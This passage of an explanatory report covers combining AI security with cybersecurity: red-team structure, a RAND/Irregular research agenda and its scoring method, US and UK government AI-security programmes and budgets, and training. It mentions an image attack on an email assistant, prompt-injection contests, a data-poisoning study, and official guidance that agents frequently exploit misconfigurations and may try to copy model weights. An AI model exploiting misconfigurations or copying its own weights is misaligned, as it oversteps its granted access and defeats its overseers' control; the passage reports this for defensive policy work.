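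Other critics think that AI is too different from software for a merger to work. Some want separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate bounty schemes for finding them. They worry that cybersecurity's rules would impose the wrong structure on a field still changing quickly. A separate reporting centre could make sense for a weakness that has no patch. But the image attack on the email assistant requires a change to the mail program as much as to the model, so the centre would have to decide where to send the report.

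### Specialists who cooperate

The argument is about teams that work apart, and it doesn't show that anyone needs training in both fields. A security engineer and an AI researcher who compared notes daily could find the image attack, and each would probably know their own subject better than someone who had divided their time between the two. Sinha and colleagues would accept either a conventional team with added AI experts or an AI team with added security experts.

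Even when teams cooperate, people share only what they think matters. The AI team in the example had rated the strange link as minor and might have left it out of its report. A few people who know both fields could catch omissions like this, so not everyone on the team would need training in both.

A controlled trial could settle much of this. Organisers would plant flaws in several copies of one system, some in the model, some in the software and some that involve both. They would give the copies to three groups of equal size and skill. The first would work as two teams that never speak, the second as two teams that exchange findings every day, and the third as one mixed team. If the teams that exchanged findings did as well as the mixed team, companies could keep their current departments and have them meet more often. Sinha and colleagues base their argument on the literature review and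 earlier changes in technology, not on a trial like this. The evidence so far therefore supports joint testing more strongly than joint training.

### What a panel of experts would do first

In an agenda from RAND and Irregular, Gekker and colleagues tried to work out what the field should do next. They began with a list of 60 possible projects and five interviews, having sent 30 invitations. At a workshop, seven people from industry, four from government and three from civil society then added projects and rated the importance of each from 1 to 5. Seven more experts rated how much effort each project would take, and researchers searched public sources for existing work. The final list had 68 projects.

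Before averaging the importance ratings, the team converted the five marks to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. It then calculated:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing projects + 1))

The added 1 stands for the new project, which gets an equal share of the credit with those already under way. These were the ten highest scores on each measure, before the team merged some overlapping entries:

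| Rank | Importance | Score | Cost-effectiveness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter theft and sabotage by other states | 46.89 | Hub of guidance and training materials | 2.29 |
| 2 | Government sharing of threat intelligence with AI companies | 46.75 | Auditing protocols for AI companies and systems | 1.74 |
| 3 | Permission frameworks for agents | 46.00 | Specifications for top-tier red-teaming | 1.27 |
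| 4 | Confidential computing | 42.73 | Advice on responding to AI incidents | 1.00 |
| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | 41.00 | Risk management for agents | 0.84 |
| 6 | Public-private investment in security | 38.50 | Threat models for AI that attacks its host systems | 0.65 |
| 7 | Organisations for sharing incident information | 37.89 | Protocols for reporting incidents | 0.59 |
| 8 | Auditing protocols for AI companies and systems | 36.83 | Technical security standards | 0.54 |
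| 9 | Secure weight module | 35.54 | Analysis of which hacking abilities lead to which social harms | 0.53 |
| 10 | Formal verification of security properties | 35.20 | Agreed terminology | 0.51 |

The conversion gives the top mark so much weight that a project half the raters love will beat one that everyone thinks is very good. If ten people all rate a project 4, it scores 10. If five rate it 3 and five rate it 5, the plain average is still 4, but the project scores 50.5.

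A single rating can change the top of the list. With at most 14 raters, the deterrence strategy could score 46.89 only if nine people rated it and four of them gave it a 5. If one of those four had given it a 4, it would have scored 36.89 and come seventh. The exact order therefore means very little, and the list is more useful as a record of what a small group of well-informed people worry about.

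Easy projects that few others have started tend to rank highest in the cost-effectiveness column. The resource hub ranks first, although its importance score is 8.75, less than a fifth of the deterrence strategy's. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes the cost-effective projects as foundations that the field lacks, and says that many of the most important projects are among the hardest.

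Auditing and red-teaming, which Irregular sells, rank second and third for cost-effectiveness. The invited experts supplied the ratings, but Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop, and two of the company's founders are authors with equity in it. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, whose agent-monitoring tools closely match the agenda's advice on agents. These interests don't make the advice wrong, and an auditor with no financial stake might well recommend more audits too. But they are a reason to want a second panel, designed without Irregular, before anyone spends a lot of money based on the ranking.

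In the agenda's detailed chapters, Gekker and colleagues say that too few people understand AI systems, adversarial machine learning and the relevant attackers well enough to audit an AI company, so they think training has to come first. They say that no commercial red team can fully imitate an OC5 attacker. They want machine-learning and security people to work together on threat models of agents, because they expect threat models made without security people to be too abstract to act on, and those made without machine-learning people to be too narrow to account for how threats will change.

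The workshop can't show how common expertise in both fields is, because it counted "Cybersecurity & AI" as a single area. Anywhere from none to all of its eight members could have known both.

### Government programmes and their budgets

A small centre inside NIST is the main US civilian body for testing advanced models. It was called the AI Safety Institute under President Biden and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after an executive order required agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence" in most official documents.

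CAISSI's October 2026 guidance on control incidents shows how the two fields can work together. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the centre wrote it with the NSA's AI security centre and CISA. They combined NIST's standard guide to security incidents with CAISSI's experience of testing leading models. Some of the advice would suit any sensitive network, such as running drills and giving programs the least access they need. Other advice comes from watching how agents behave. National Law Review reports that developers should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, and should block them from copying model weights.

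NIST also plans to revise the standard guide itself. MeriTalk says the agency is considering one part on security incidents that involve AI and another on misuse and malfunction. A task group of organisations that build and test highly capable agents will discuss how to monitor and contain such agents.

CAISSI gets only $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. That implies a budget of around $80 million for the UK AI Security Institute, which worked on the 250-document poisoning study. One CAISSI director lasted days in April, the next lasted a few months, and the head of NIST is now filling in. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear for its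 independence, though others think being closer to the president could bring it more money.

Congress may increase the budget. In June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to establish the centre in law and give it $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this insufficient. He proposed $100 million and an end to the bill's cap on the number of "critical technical experts", then withdrew both changes because nobody yet knew the right figures.

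Research on AI security as a subject of its own is at an early stage. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave the National Academies $250,000 for a workshop and a paper on research priorities, according to the grant record, NSF's *EAGER*. The workshop took place in April 2026, and its agenda, *Securing AI Systems* (National Academies, 2026), lists speakers and moderators from Microsoft, Google, Meta, NIST and several universities. One session was on how to define AI security, and another was on how far old principles such as least privilege apply to AI. The workshop paper was still in progress in August, the month the grant ended. *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026) describes a separate National Academies paper, published in June, on how AI affects cybersecurity in general.

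Two agencies that fund riskier research also sent people to the April meeting. The SABER programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is meant to build a red team that attacks both battlefield AI models and the equipment around them. This is close to what Sinha and colleagues recommend. ARIA, a British agency modelled on DARPA, launched its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 to look for mathematical guarantees about how AI systems behave. Kathleen Fisher of ARIA opened the meeting's first session with a talk on how AI, cybersecurity and formal methods are converging.

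### Training people for both

Security teams have to change some of their habits to test AI. A model may respond differently to the same attack the next time, so Sinha and colleagues advise repeating tests under varied conditions and searching deliberately for rare failures. They also want teams to bring in outside experts when needed, such as virologists if a model might help someone make a biological weapon.

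Before an exercise begins, conventional red teams agree with the system's owner on what they may attack, which attacker they are imitating, and who will report any flaws. An AI team could adopt this practice within weeks. Learning to find a way through a company's network takes much longer, so hiring someone who already has that skill will probably be quicker.

Most public funding for training is still only proposed. The House committee that approved the CAISI bill also approved one to have the NSF support training for people who can build trustworthy AI, and another to expand its AI education and workforce programmes. A third would permanently establish in law the National AI Research Resource, a 2024 pilot that gives researchers and students access to expensive computers and data. That access could matter for security because a student can learn to attack a web server on a laptop but would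 have to train dozens of language models to repeat the poisoning study.

Gekker and colleagues suggest cheaper ways to start. Their resource hub would have a short section for programmers who build with AI but don't intend to become security experts, and could later add practical exercises. They also propose contests in which teams take turns building a service and attacking one another's. Gray Swan's prompt-injection competitions already let people from either field, including newcomers, practise against real models, but they mostly reward fooling the model. A contest for people who want to learn both subjects would also need flaws in the software around the model, and some prizes that require using both subjects together.
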